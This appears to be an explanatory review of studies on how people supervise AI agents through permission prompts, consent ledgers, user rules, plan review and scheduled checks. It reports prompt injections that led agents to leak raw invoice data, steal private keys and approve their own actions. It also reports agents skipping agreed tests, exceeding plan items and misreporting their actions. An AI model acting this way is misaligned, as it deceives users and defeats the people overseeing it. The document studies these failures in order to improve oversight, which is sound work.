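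The testers may have been careless because they were working on someone else's project and had little to lose, although they may also have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. But the sample is large enough that chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way.

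The percentage is specific to coding commands. A command takes some expertise to read, but it usually contains most of what a reviewer needs. A prompt from a computer-use agent can be as plain as "Pay €296 to this hotel", and more people would probably notice a wrong amount. But that sentence is only the agent's description of a click, and reading it carefully doesn't help if the agent has misread the page.

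The conditions that wear down attention carry over to screens, where most requests are harmless, look alike and interrupt something else. Claude Opus 5 averaged 24 actions on the short tasks timed by Aggarwal and colleagues and 316 on the long ones, so a user who had to approve every action would reach the fiftieth prompt in the third short task or about a sixth of the way through a long one. With two prompts per booking, the user would reach it in the 25th booking. The experiment covered single sessions, so it doesn't show whether the habit also builds up over weeks.

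Claude Code's usage data suggest the same thing, but it is easier to read too much into them. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 3% of requests deserved refusal. A plan also gives the user more to disagree with, and rejecting it may just mean asking for a revision. Still, the rejected plans show that users don't accept everything Claude Code presents.

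### Better prompts

These results may reflect bad prompts, and people might decide better if they could see what an action would lead to. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on agents that use software functions in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains a prompt injection, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

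Their Cumulative Consent Ledger gathers this history from a trusted record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. When the agent reads inputs z₁ to z_k and writes a new file z′, the ledger applies the rule

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

L stands for everything a file was derived from. A new file inherits the ancestry of all its inputs, even if the agent used only part of them, so in the example report.csv stays linked to the raw invoice rows whatever it is named. The ledger shows the user that the attachment came from raw rows and that the proposed action would send it to the auditor. It quotes the original restriction above this statement, links to the supporting events, and leaves the decision to the user.

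Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions. Half of the requests were harmful. The chronological log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the difference between them reflects how the facts were organised.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Decisions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.3% | 16.3 s |
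| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original restriction and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Organising it by consequence seemed to help further and to save about five seconds per decision. After adjustment for differences between tasks, people with the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than people with the log. However, the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have made no difference.

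Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The ledger gave no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the ledger or the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to convey a chain of files, and suggest showing the derivation step by step.

The volunteers also saw a harmful request every other time. If only one in several hundred requests were harmful, people would probably look less closely, and the study can't show whether the ledger would still help.

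The display also depends on a complete record. When Hossain and colleagues tested its monitor separately, it raised an alert for 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and for 51 when parts of the record were missing. Complete records are harder to get for computer-use agents, because an agent can copy text from one window to another without any function call that names the data. For a hotel booking, a simpler display of the user's original limits beside the actual dates, price and cancellation terms would be enough.

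### Rules that users write in advance

Standing rules are another remedy, because a user who sets them calmly beforehand doesn't have to stay alert later. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

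Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
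| Actions beyond the task blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approval rate when asked about an action beyond the task | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions that people blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with their own rules than with approval of every action. It was also 14.5 points lower than in the model-based group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules clearly reduced the number of prompts, but the estimate of total time saved was too uncertain to show a benefit.

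Wrongly blocked actions were rare. People who approved every action individually blocked 5.9% of the necessary ones, and the model-based group blocked 3.1%. In the randomly assigned part of Yan's sample, completion of necessary actions was 3.8 points higher with users' own rules than when users approved every action, though the lower bound of the interval is zero.

The rules protected so little mainly because most of them left the decision to a prompt during the day, and people usually said yes. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

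It isn't clear why they said yes more often than the others. The strictest participants may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompts, but that can't explain the whole difference. For spending, 31 of 35 participants chose "ask", and 19 of them approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four had been asked and all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% among people who had to approve every action. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but the study didn't test this.

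Some of these approvals were reasonable, since an action beyond the assigned task isn't always unwelcome. Most people in every group, for example, approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Other approvals look more serious. People with their own rules approved a public post about their travels 48% of the time when asked, compared with 21% for people who decided on every action. No real money or data was at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes.

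Yan's categories were also broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport that the user wanted, so "ask" was a sensible answer for spending. But in the private-information category, every action went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked nothing the task required. Only ten of 35 participants chose it, probably because they couldn't know that in advance. Yan suggests building narrower rules from experience. For example, after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients.

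People asked to approve every action did much better here than Anthropic's testers, refusing about 60% of the unrequested actions. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third described something outside the task, which all made refusal more likely. Their result is probably closer to how a new user would do in the first few minutes, and Anthropic's to how people do in long sessions where bad requests are rare.

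### How practitioners decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use coding agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those who did, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third looked mainly at the file named in the request. These answers are self-reported, and the experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that people read carefully less often than they think.

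Practitioners look more closely at requests when they expect trouble. More than three quarters said they examined requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. Almost all were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% were more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment. This is sensible as long as dangerous requests are recognizable, but the auditor's report.csv would have passed most of these tests.

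Many people also have limits they would keep whatever the task. In the survey, 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never grant full administrator rights. The first two limits are fairly easy to keep for a coding agent confined to one folder but much harder for a computer-use agent, because a screenshot includes whatever is visible, such as a message open beside the booking page.

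Attention also changed with experience and pressure. A third of the respondents had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, would read nothing and just test the result. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against systems that learn permissions from past approvals, because repeated quick approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than what the user wants. The same problem affects Yan's proposal to derive narrower rules from repeated approvals, although the user would have to confirm each new rule.

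When asked what they would change, interviewees mostly wanted a log of what the agent had done and finer control over what it may access. Salerno and colleagues add their own recommendation that prompts show whether the user could undo an action. Today, the prompt for deleting a file may be the same whether or not the file has a backup, even though only a deletion without a backup deserves careful review.

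### Interruption, waiting and switched-off prompts

Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt when they had to approve every action. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with a short description and 33 seconds with the ledger. At these rates, a person would spend roughly 4, 8 or 17 minutes approving actions for a booking with 30 prompts. At GPT-6 Astra's pace of 4.7 seconds per action, the agent itself would need less than two and a half minutes.

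With only two prompts, the same careful display takes about a minute of the user's time. In practice, prompts can therefore be detailed or frequent but not both, because a user who has to approve every action doesn't have time to study each request. The estimates leave out the time before the user notices the request and the effort of returning to other work afterwards. OpenAI reduces the number of interruptions by letting the agent combine several risky actions into one request if they are imminent and well defined.

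Users who find the prompts too disruptive can avoid them. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, who complained that "Every 10 seconds I have to click something", sometimes went straight to a mode without approvals. According to Anthropic's data on Claude Code, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt as of June 2026. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can do almost anything a command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed.

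Switching prompts off carries little risk when the agent runs in a sandbox with nothing valuable inside, and Anthropic's figures don't separate these cases from the rest. But a design that asks about everything can protect users less than one that asks rarely, if it leads them to switch the prompts off altogether.

Computer-use agents also let users who tire of confirming each action stop doing so. Claude in Chrome users can allow everything on a site or choose "Skip all approvals", and Codex users can choose "Always allow" for the browser. In the Claude Cowork side panel for Chrome, manual approval is no longer the default. Instead, Claude's automated check examines each action and involves the user only when needed.

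## Reviewing the plan and sharing the work

When an agent asks for approval of a single click, the user often can't tell where the click will lead. With plan review, the agent writes a plan for the whole task, and the user reads, edits or rejects it before the agent starts. The user answers one longer question at the beginning, while still at the computer and thinking about the task.

### From a draft to a run

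In the Lisbon booking, plan review might go like this:

1. *Draft.* The agent proposes to search a hotel site for double rooms from 12 to 14 March, keep those under €150 a night with free cancellation, choose the best rated, fill in the guest's details and stop before paying.
2. *Edit.* The user changes "the best rated" to "the closest to the old town".
3. *Accept.* The user approves the revised plan, and the program lets the agent begin.
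4. *Execute.* The agent works through the plan.
5. *Handle departures.* No room meets all the conditions. The agent either returns to the user with a new plan or relaxes a condition by itself and carries on.

Approving a plan is much less useful if the agent can relax conditions by itself. Cheng and colleagues list the user's involvement in replanning as a separate design choice from editing the first plan, so a product can offer one without the other.

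Some departures from the plan are also easier to detect than others. In the classic side panel of Claude in Chrome, the plan lists the websites Claude may use and the approach it will follow. Anthropic requires a new approval if Claude needs a site that isn't in the plan. Software can check a web address against a list, but someone has to interpret the agent's actions to tell whether it is still following the approach.

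### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that combines plan review with shared execution. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a user can add to a plan. A user asks for a laptop charger, and the agent proposes to look on Amazon. The request is clear, but the user knows that only the manufacturer's site officially sells the charger.

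An orchestrator leads a team of agents that control a browser, write code and handle files. It also treats the user as a member of the team and can assign work to them. If a request is unclear, the orchestrator asks a question first. It then drafts a plan in which each item has a title, a description and the name of the agent responsible. The user can rewrite items, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan. The agents don't start work until the user accepts the plan.

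During the run, the orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the plan still works. If it doesn't, the orchestrator drafts a new one and asks the user to approve it. Otherwise it checks whether the current item is complete, moves on if it is, and tells the responsible agent what to do next.

Large departures from the plan therefore go back to the user, if the orchestrator detects them. Smaller ones may not, because an agent can take several actions within one plan item and change its approach without consulting the orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often found agents doing more than the item described.

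The plan items are also broad. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, the median plan had two items. The median successful run took 114 seconds, with typically five seconds between recorded events, so each item covered roughly ten events. The branching programs that Foerster and colleagues generate in advance leave the agent far less freedom but are too long for most users to review. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain sentences because people can read and edit them easily, and accepted that such plans can't express branches.

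### Taking over and handing back

Magentic-UI displays the agent's browser inside its own window. When the user clicks in it, the agent stops and the user has control immediately. The interface reminds the user to tell the agent about any changes before it resumes. Otherwise, the agent might continue from a page the user has already left.

The orchestrator can also ask the user for help, for instance with a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated visitors. It is instructed to try the other agents first. Mozannar and colleagues chose this rule by experimenting with the system, because they had no reliable measure of when an interruption is worthwhile.

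Approval prompts remain as another layer of oversight. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking is possibly irreversible, so a language model determines whether a given click needs approval.

Other systems share the work in more limited ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "return of control" in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which lets a person change the details of a proposed action or add context before it goes ahead. OpenAI's Operator had a "watch mode" that required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. The same report cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to be moving from approving actions in advance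 to intervening during the run, though the finding doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

### How well Magentic-UI worked

To measure how much help benefits the agents, Mozannar and colleagues replaced the human with a language model that commented on plans and answered the agents' questions. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research and file handling. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model when they ran the tests in spring 2025.

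The system answered 30.3% of tasks correctly without help and 42.6% with a simulated user running on the stronger o4-mini. It answered 51.9% correctly with a simulated user that was no more capable than the system but had background information, including a human-written solution plan. It asked this second user for help in only 10% of tasks.

These figures understate the human contribution, because the informed user did more than answer questions during the run. It also commented on plans and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. The gain from the stronger helper may not depend on collaboration. When the whole system ran on o4-mini without a user, it scored 42.5% on a different set of GAIA questions. A question-answering test also doesn't measure whether a supervisor would prevent a harmful action.

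Twelve people then spent an hour with the system, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They gave it 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nine of the 12 found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently.

Participants usually edited plans to add personal preferences. Five found the plans wordy or thought individual items contained too much. Many also changed the plan during the run, with mixed results, and three were disappointed that the agent hadn't incorporated their changes. Three participants, possibly including some of the same people, found it excessive to have to approve a new plan they had just asked for.

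Some users took over from the agent to correct errors, such as when it selected Monday prices after being told to use weekend ones. Others wanted to enter sensitive information themselves, make a choice or look around. Four asked for a way to correct an earlier part of the task and rerun it from there, because they had noticed the error too late. Two returned to a task and found it hard to work out what had happened, which makes takeover harder for people who run agents in the background.

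In a separate security test, none of 24 attack scenarios succeeded against the default system. When the researchers switched off the protections, prompt injections caused the agent to steal private keys and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. An approval button therefore protects the user only if the agent can't access it. The default system combined plan approval, action prompts and sandboxing, so the test doesn't show how much plan approval contributed.

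Mozannar and colleagues didn't compare people who reviewed plans with people who didn't, and they didn't measure whether the system saved time.

### Four strategies compared

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compares four strategies more directly, in a study with 48 participants in a live web environment. The strategies differ in how work is delegated and how closely the person is involved.

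Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as strongly or as reliably once such an action became visible.

Preventing problematic actions can still be valuable when people are no better at stopping them. If *p* is the share of runs in which a problematic action appears and *c* is the share of those in which the person corrects it, then

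p × (1 − c)

is the share in which it goes uncorrected. Suppose that plan review halves *p* from 40% to 20%, while *c* stays at 25%. Uncorrected problems then fall from 30% of runs to 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a plan can protect a user who is no more vigilant than before. In the 20% of runs where a problem still appears, that user misses three out of four.

Chen and colleagues explain that intervention depended on whether participants could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgment. Participants could see a risky action and still miss the problem because they took the action for a routine part of the task. In the hotel booking, a user might see the agent leave the insurance box ticked and not question it, because forms often contain many boxes. A message that the box adds €18 to the price would probably help this user more than a pause button.

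One of Magentic-UI's testers noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and objected that this rather defeated the point, but did nothing about it, saying, "I'm just gonna trust it." A clearer warning might not have changed that decision.

Participants' ratings didn't consistently favour one strategy. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context. No strategy was therefore an obvious choice for designers based on workload or usability. Trust is also an ambiguous measure of oversight, since users may trust an agent more because they understand it better or because the plan looks professional.

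Forty-eight people is a small sample for comparing four strategies, especially since intervention can be measured only in runs where something goes wrong. Plan review reduces the number of these runs and may remove the obvious problems, leaving ones that are harder to spot. People may then appear worse at intervening even though they are just as attentive. Live websites make the setting realistic, but they can change between participants.

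The results also make it hard to tell why problematic actions became rarer. Users may have removed bad ideas from the plans, or the agents may have behaved better because they had a plan to follow. In the second case, problematic actions would have become rarer even if users had approved every plan without reading it.

### What an approved plan proves

The main objection to plan review is that people may approve a plan without reading it, and the agent may not follow the plan they approved. Evidence supports both concerns, much of it from coding agents.

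*From Plan to Action* (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models and eight variations of the plan. A standard plan helped the agent fix more software problems, and periodic reminders reduced violations of the plan. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan. A user who approves a poor plan without reading it may therefore get worse results than one who never asks for a plan.

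People can also misjudge plans they do read. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card, in a simulated environment. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users were suitably involved in carrying it out. But users easily came to trust plans that only looked plausible.

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through with little review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later or could reverse it. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Relying on later checks instead of reviewing the plan closely, like skipping live monitoring, is riskier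 with an agent that sends messages or makes bookings as it works.

Even a careful reader can miss errors in a plan, because the plan may depend on facts it doesn't mention. One practitioner described a plan that overlooked a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. The restriction made the proposed design impossible, but readers couldn't tell from the text that anything was missing.

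Approval rates alone can't establish how carefully people read plans. Felder and colleagues cite a coding system called HULA, whose users approved 82% of its plans. Careful readers would also approve that many if most of the plans were good.

According to Felder and colleagues, developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues nevertheless sometimes relied on the approved plan instead of checking the result, assuming that the agent had followed it. Anthropic encourages a similar habit in its store listing for Claude in Chrome, which reads "Review Claude's approach once, then let it run", although Claude still asks before certain irreversible actions.

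### Making a plan easier to challenge

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a planning tool for coding agents that addresses both parts of the objection. A Waypoint plan lists its assumptions and marks whether each rests on evidence in the code, an outside source, a check still to be done or only the agent's assertion. It also records what the agent inspected and what it couldn't reach. Important decisions appear with the alternatives the agent rejected, while technical detail stays collapsed.

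The user can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a condition that the finished work must meet. The agent then revises the plan, and the tool keeps every version. After approval, the agent must test each condition it can and attach the evidence. It must not tick off conditions that the plan reserves for human judgment.

For a hotel booking, the list of assumptions might read "breakfast not required: no evidence" and "any district is acceptable: no evidence". The user would see two guesses that could go unnoticed in an ordinary plan with the step "choose a suitable hotel". The list would probably still omit the insurance box, because the agent hasn't seen the payment page yet.

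Sixteen developers each planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Separate requests and comments by developers | 54 | 83 |
| – about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
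| – about what the software must do | 7 | 15 |
| – about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average implementation time | 15.0 min | 21.7 min |
| Average implementation cost | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Developers used Waypoint to question more of what mattered and spent less effort making the plan readable. But they still reviewed selectively, and in seven of the 32 sessions the developer made no requests or comments.

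Whether Waypoint improved participants' understanding is uncertain. Fifteen of the 16 thought it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but a quiz found no significant difference. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, at 3.88 against 3.38 on a five-point scale. Waypoint could have made them more confident without adding to their knowledge, but the quiz was a weak test of this because it had only three questions, two about the existing software and one about the plan.

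The best evidence against the objection is that agents followed 94% of the requests in Waypoint plans and 61% of those in ordinary plans. In six of the seven failures with ordinary plans, the agent skipped tests, a final check or delivery in stages that it had agreed to. But the totals are small, and the requests differed between the groups. Waypoint's instructions for carrying out the plan may also explain more of the difference than the developers' reading does, because the instructions make the agent go back to each condition and account for it. That would fit the finding in *From Plan to Action* that reminders help.

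None of this affected the test results. All 32 implementations passed every test of the requested behaviour, as did 16 that agents produced without a plan. However, the tests were incomplete. One implementation from the ordinary plan mode passed them all even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile parts. Someone comparing the work with the plan could have noticed the omission.

An approved plan is therefore only weak evidence of what an agent will do, but reviewers can use it to judge what the agent did. This works best when the plan's conditions can be checked. A reviewer can check a booking against "two nights from 12 March, no more than €300 in total, free cancellation" but not against "find a good hotel". Computer-use agents lack the ready-made tests that programmers have, so a person or software that reads the screen would have to do more of the checking. Even in Waypoint's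 coding tasks, 49 of the 210 conditions were left to human judgment. Reviewers can also use the trace to compare a run with its plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied how people do this kind of checking with Magentic-UI.

### Delay and outdated plans

Plan review delays the start of the work. In the Waypoint study, review and revision took about 45% of the combined time for review and implementation, compared with 35% in the ordinary plan mode. This includes time the agent spent revising. One participant would use Waypoint for a new feature but not for a small bug fix.

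The same reasoning applies to agents that use the screen. Claude Opus 5 averaged 86 seconds on short tasks and 23 minutes on long ones, so a user who takes a minute to read and accept a plan adds about 70% to the time for a short task but only about 4% for a long one. Longer tasks tend to need longer plans, which take more time to read, so the real difference is smaller. Mozannar and colleagues expect editing to become too laborious as plans grow, and suggest showing plans in layers or marking the items on which the agent needs the user's opinion.

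Reviewing a plan takes effort, but the user does it while present, which avoids the waiting that prompts during a run can cause. Plan review loses some of this benefit if the agent keeps returning with new plans. On a set of difficult browser puzzles, Magentic-UI replanned in 52.9% of tasks.

A plan can also go out of date between approval and action. The chosen room may sell out, or its price may rise above the limit. *EnvOS* (2026) tested how Claude Opus 5 performs when information changes without notice during a run. In ten pairs of tasks, the agent always succeeded when a review step displayed the current record before the agent committed, and never succeeded without that step. In another test, the agent received a notice of the change. It reread the page with the current information before choosing in all seven successful runs, but not in the one failed run.

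Plans stay valid longer if they state conditions instead of specific choices. If a plan doesn't name a hotel, for example, the agent can replace a room that has sold out without breaking the agreement. But this also gives the agent more discretion, and the user won't know which hotel it has picked until later. Saved plans need even more care because they can go out of date. Magentic-UI can save a finished run as a plan to reuse, such as for booking the same shuttle to work every day. Even if the user read the plan closely the first time, the timetable, price or website may have changed by the tenth booking.

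## Calculating when the agent should pause

A user who has approved a plan still has to decide when to check the agent's work. If the user waits until the end of the run, an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. Checking after every step prevents that but wastes time when most steps are right. Given estimates of how often the agent errs and how long checks and repairs take, a program can calculate which pauses save the most time.

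Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed such a calculation and tested it on people supervising a simulated agent.

### How people search for a mistake

The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. Each person supervised five tasks, such as booking a hotel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and making soup in the video game Overcooked. They checked every step of the first task, but only the final result of the others.

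When something went wrong, participants nearly always did the same four things in the same order:

1. *Confirm.* They compared the final screen with what they had wanted.
2. *Diagnose.* If it looked wrong, they went back through the record from the beginning until they found the first wrong step.
3. *Correct.* They told the agent what it should have done.
4. *Redo.* They waited while the agent repeated that step and everything after it.

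All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 included a diagnosis and 33 included a correction. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's reported and actual actions. In one booking, the activity list gave the arrival date as 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One said checking every step would be more trouble than doing the task alone. ChatGPT Agent let users take control at any time, but six participants still didn't know when to look.

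### From the pattern to a formula

To turn this pattern into a calculation, Zhou and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions:

- Each step is clearly right or wrong.
- After a wrong step, everything that follows is wrong too, until the user corrects it.
- A user who checks the current state always judges it correctly. If it is right, all earlier steps count as right.
- A user who finds an error searches forward from the last confirmed step, one step at a time.

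Let p_m be the probability that the agent gets step m right. If the user last confirmed step i, the probability that everything up to step j is right is

P(i,j) = p_{i+1} × p_{i+2} × … × p_j

With ten steps at 90% each, this is only 35%. The probability that the first error is at step m is

F(i,m) = P(i,m−1) × (1 − p_m)

T[i,j] is the expected time for checks and repairs from step i to the end of the task, if the next check comes after step j. With fixed times c to confirm, d to diagnose one step and r to redo one, the formula is

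T[i,j] = c + P(i,j) × V[j] + Σ_{m=i+1}^{j} F(i,m) × ((m − i) × d + (j − m + 1) × r + V[m−1])

V[i] = the smallest T[i,j] for any j after i

Each check takes the user time c. If everything is right, the run continues from step j, and the expected remaining time with the best schedule is V[j]. If the first error was at step m, the user inspects m − i steps to find it, and the agent redoes everything from m to j. Step m − 1 is then the last confirmed step, so the expected remaining time is V[m−1]. The full version lets all the times vary from step to step.

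The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. It also leaves out the time the user spends explaining a correction. Every error needs a correction no matter when the user finds it, so including this time wouldn't change the best schedule.

The program works backwards from the last step, N. There is always a check after step N, and nothing remains after it, so V[N] is zero. From step N − 1, the only possible next check is at N. From step N − 2, the next check can come after one step or two, and the program has already calculated V for both N − 1 and N. It continues back to the start, recording the best next check for each starting point. If a user finds an error, the program looks up the next check from the last correct step. It recalculates only if the agent changes its plan.

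### A task with two steps

Suppose a task has two steps, and it takes 5 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to diagnose a step and 20 seconds to redo one. The agent gets each step right 90% of the time. The user can check after each step or only once at the end.

Start with the situation after the user has confirmed the first step. The remaining check takes 5 seconds. With a probability of 10%, the second step is wrong, which costs 3 seconds to diagnose and 20 to redo, and the user is back in the same situation:

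V[1] = 5 + 0.1 × (3 + 20 + V[1])

V[1] = 7.3 / 0.9 = 8.11 s

If the user checks after each step, each of the two steps takes 8.11 seconds, so the total is 2 × 8.11 = 16.2 seconds.

Let E be the expected time with a single check at the end. If the first step is wrong (10%), the user diagnoses one step, waits for the agent to redo both, and faces the same uncertainty again. If only the second is wrong (0.9 × 0.1 = 9%), the user inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and the situation is the one already calculated:

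E = 5 + 0.1 × (3 + 40 + E) + 0.09 × (6 + 20 + 8.11)

E = 12.37 / 0.9 = 13.7 s

The single check is therefore better. With an accuracy of 70%, the same calculation gives

V[1] = 5 + 0.3 × (23 + V[1]) = 17.0 s, or 34.0 s for both steps

E = 5 + 0.3 × (43 + E) + 0.21 × (26 + 17.0) = 38.5 s

| Accuracy per step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.7 s | 16.2 s |
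| 82% | 22.2 s | 22.3 s |
| 70% | 38.5 s | 34.0 s |

The extra check always takes 5 seconds. It mainly keeps the agent from wasting 20 seconds building a second step on a faulty first one. Above an accuracy of about 82%, first steps are faulty too rarely for the extra check to be worth the time.

### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues simulated an agent whose speed and errors they could control, to test whether the calculated schedule saves time. The errors came from real failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. A pilot study with ten people supplied the times for confirming and diagnosing.

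Forty-eight participants did each of three tasks twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a single check at the end. The error was in the same place both times, but the content differed. Each participant also did one trial without an error, so that they wouldn't expect one every time.

| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time to redo a step | Time saved by calculated checks |
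|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 20 s | 17.4% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 10 s | 7.5% |
| Playing Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 s | 15.6% |

The calculated checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. The time fell by about 29% when the error was early and about 2% when it was in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it was late. A late error leaves little work to redo, so most of the earlier checks had only added time.

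Participants checked more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis, and the agent spent 22% less time redoing steps. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the calculated checks, and seven preferred a single check at the end. More than three quarters disagreed that the checks had disrupted their work.

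The 13.54% saving applies only to runs that contain an error, because the comparison used 144 pairs of such runs. At the assumed accuracies, about a third of real runs would have no error, and extra checks would only slow them down. If checks add about 4.5% to an error-free run, as they did when the error came late, the average saving would disappear when only a quarter of runs contained an error. A more accurate agent therefore needs a new schedule with fewer checks.

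The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position, at least when all steps are equally reliable. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues placed checks at random, at frequencies from about one per task to one per step. Tasks took longer when checks were very rare or very frequent, and the calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random frequency. A product could therefore get most of the benefit from a sensible fixed interval.

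### Users who are doing something else

In the experiment, the agent's own work took up 78% of the average time, while confirming took 13% and diagnosing took 9%. The calculation treats a second of waiting the same as a second of checking. This assumption suits a user who watches the agent until the task is done, but a user who does something else while the agent repeats a step loses little time.

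If the user neither waits nor pays for the agent to redo a step in the two-step example, a single check at the end takes 12.8 seconds of the user's time at 70% accuracy, and checking after each step takes 16.9 seconds. Under this assumption, the single check is better at any accuracy. Extra checks therefore help in this example only if the user has to wait for repairs or pay for the agent's additional work.

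A user who is doing something else also takes longer to respond to a check. If the user takes 20 seconds to turn to each request, as in the earlier example of a busy approver, the extra check saves time only when the agent's accuracy per step is below about 46%, compared with 82% for a user already at the screen.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes the user's absence in its model of an agent that lacks a piece of information. In each period, the user is available with probability *a*, so an agent that can do nothing else waits 1/*a* periods on average. If a period is one minute and the user is available in a quarter of them, the average wait is four minutes. The agent can also search for the answer itself or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

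In this model, an agent with other work to do may do better by asking sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one example, the agent has an even chance of finding the answer in existing records. If it has no other work, it should search first, and the user answers half the time. If it has one more piece of independent work, it should ask immediately, and the user answers 75% of the time. By this reasoning, a booking agent could ask about its choice of hotel and compare cancellation terms while it waits. Zhou and colleagues' agent always stops at a check, so the user's absence delays it more than necessary.

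If several agents share one user, the best time for one to ask depends on what the others need. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a method that accounted for this reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for deciding when to ask. The simulations assumed that users always answer correctly.

### More accurate agents need fewer checks

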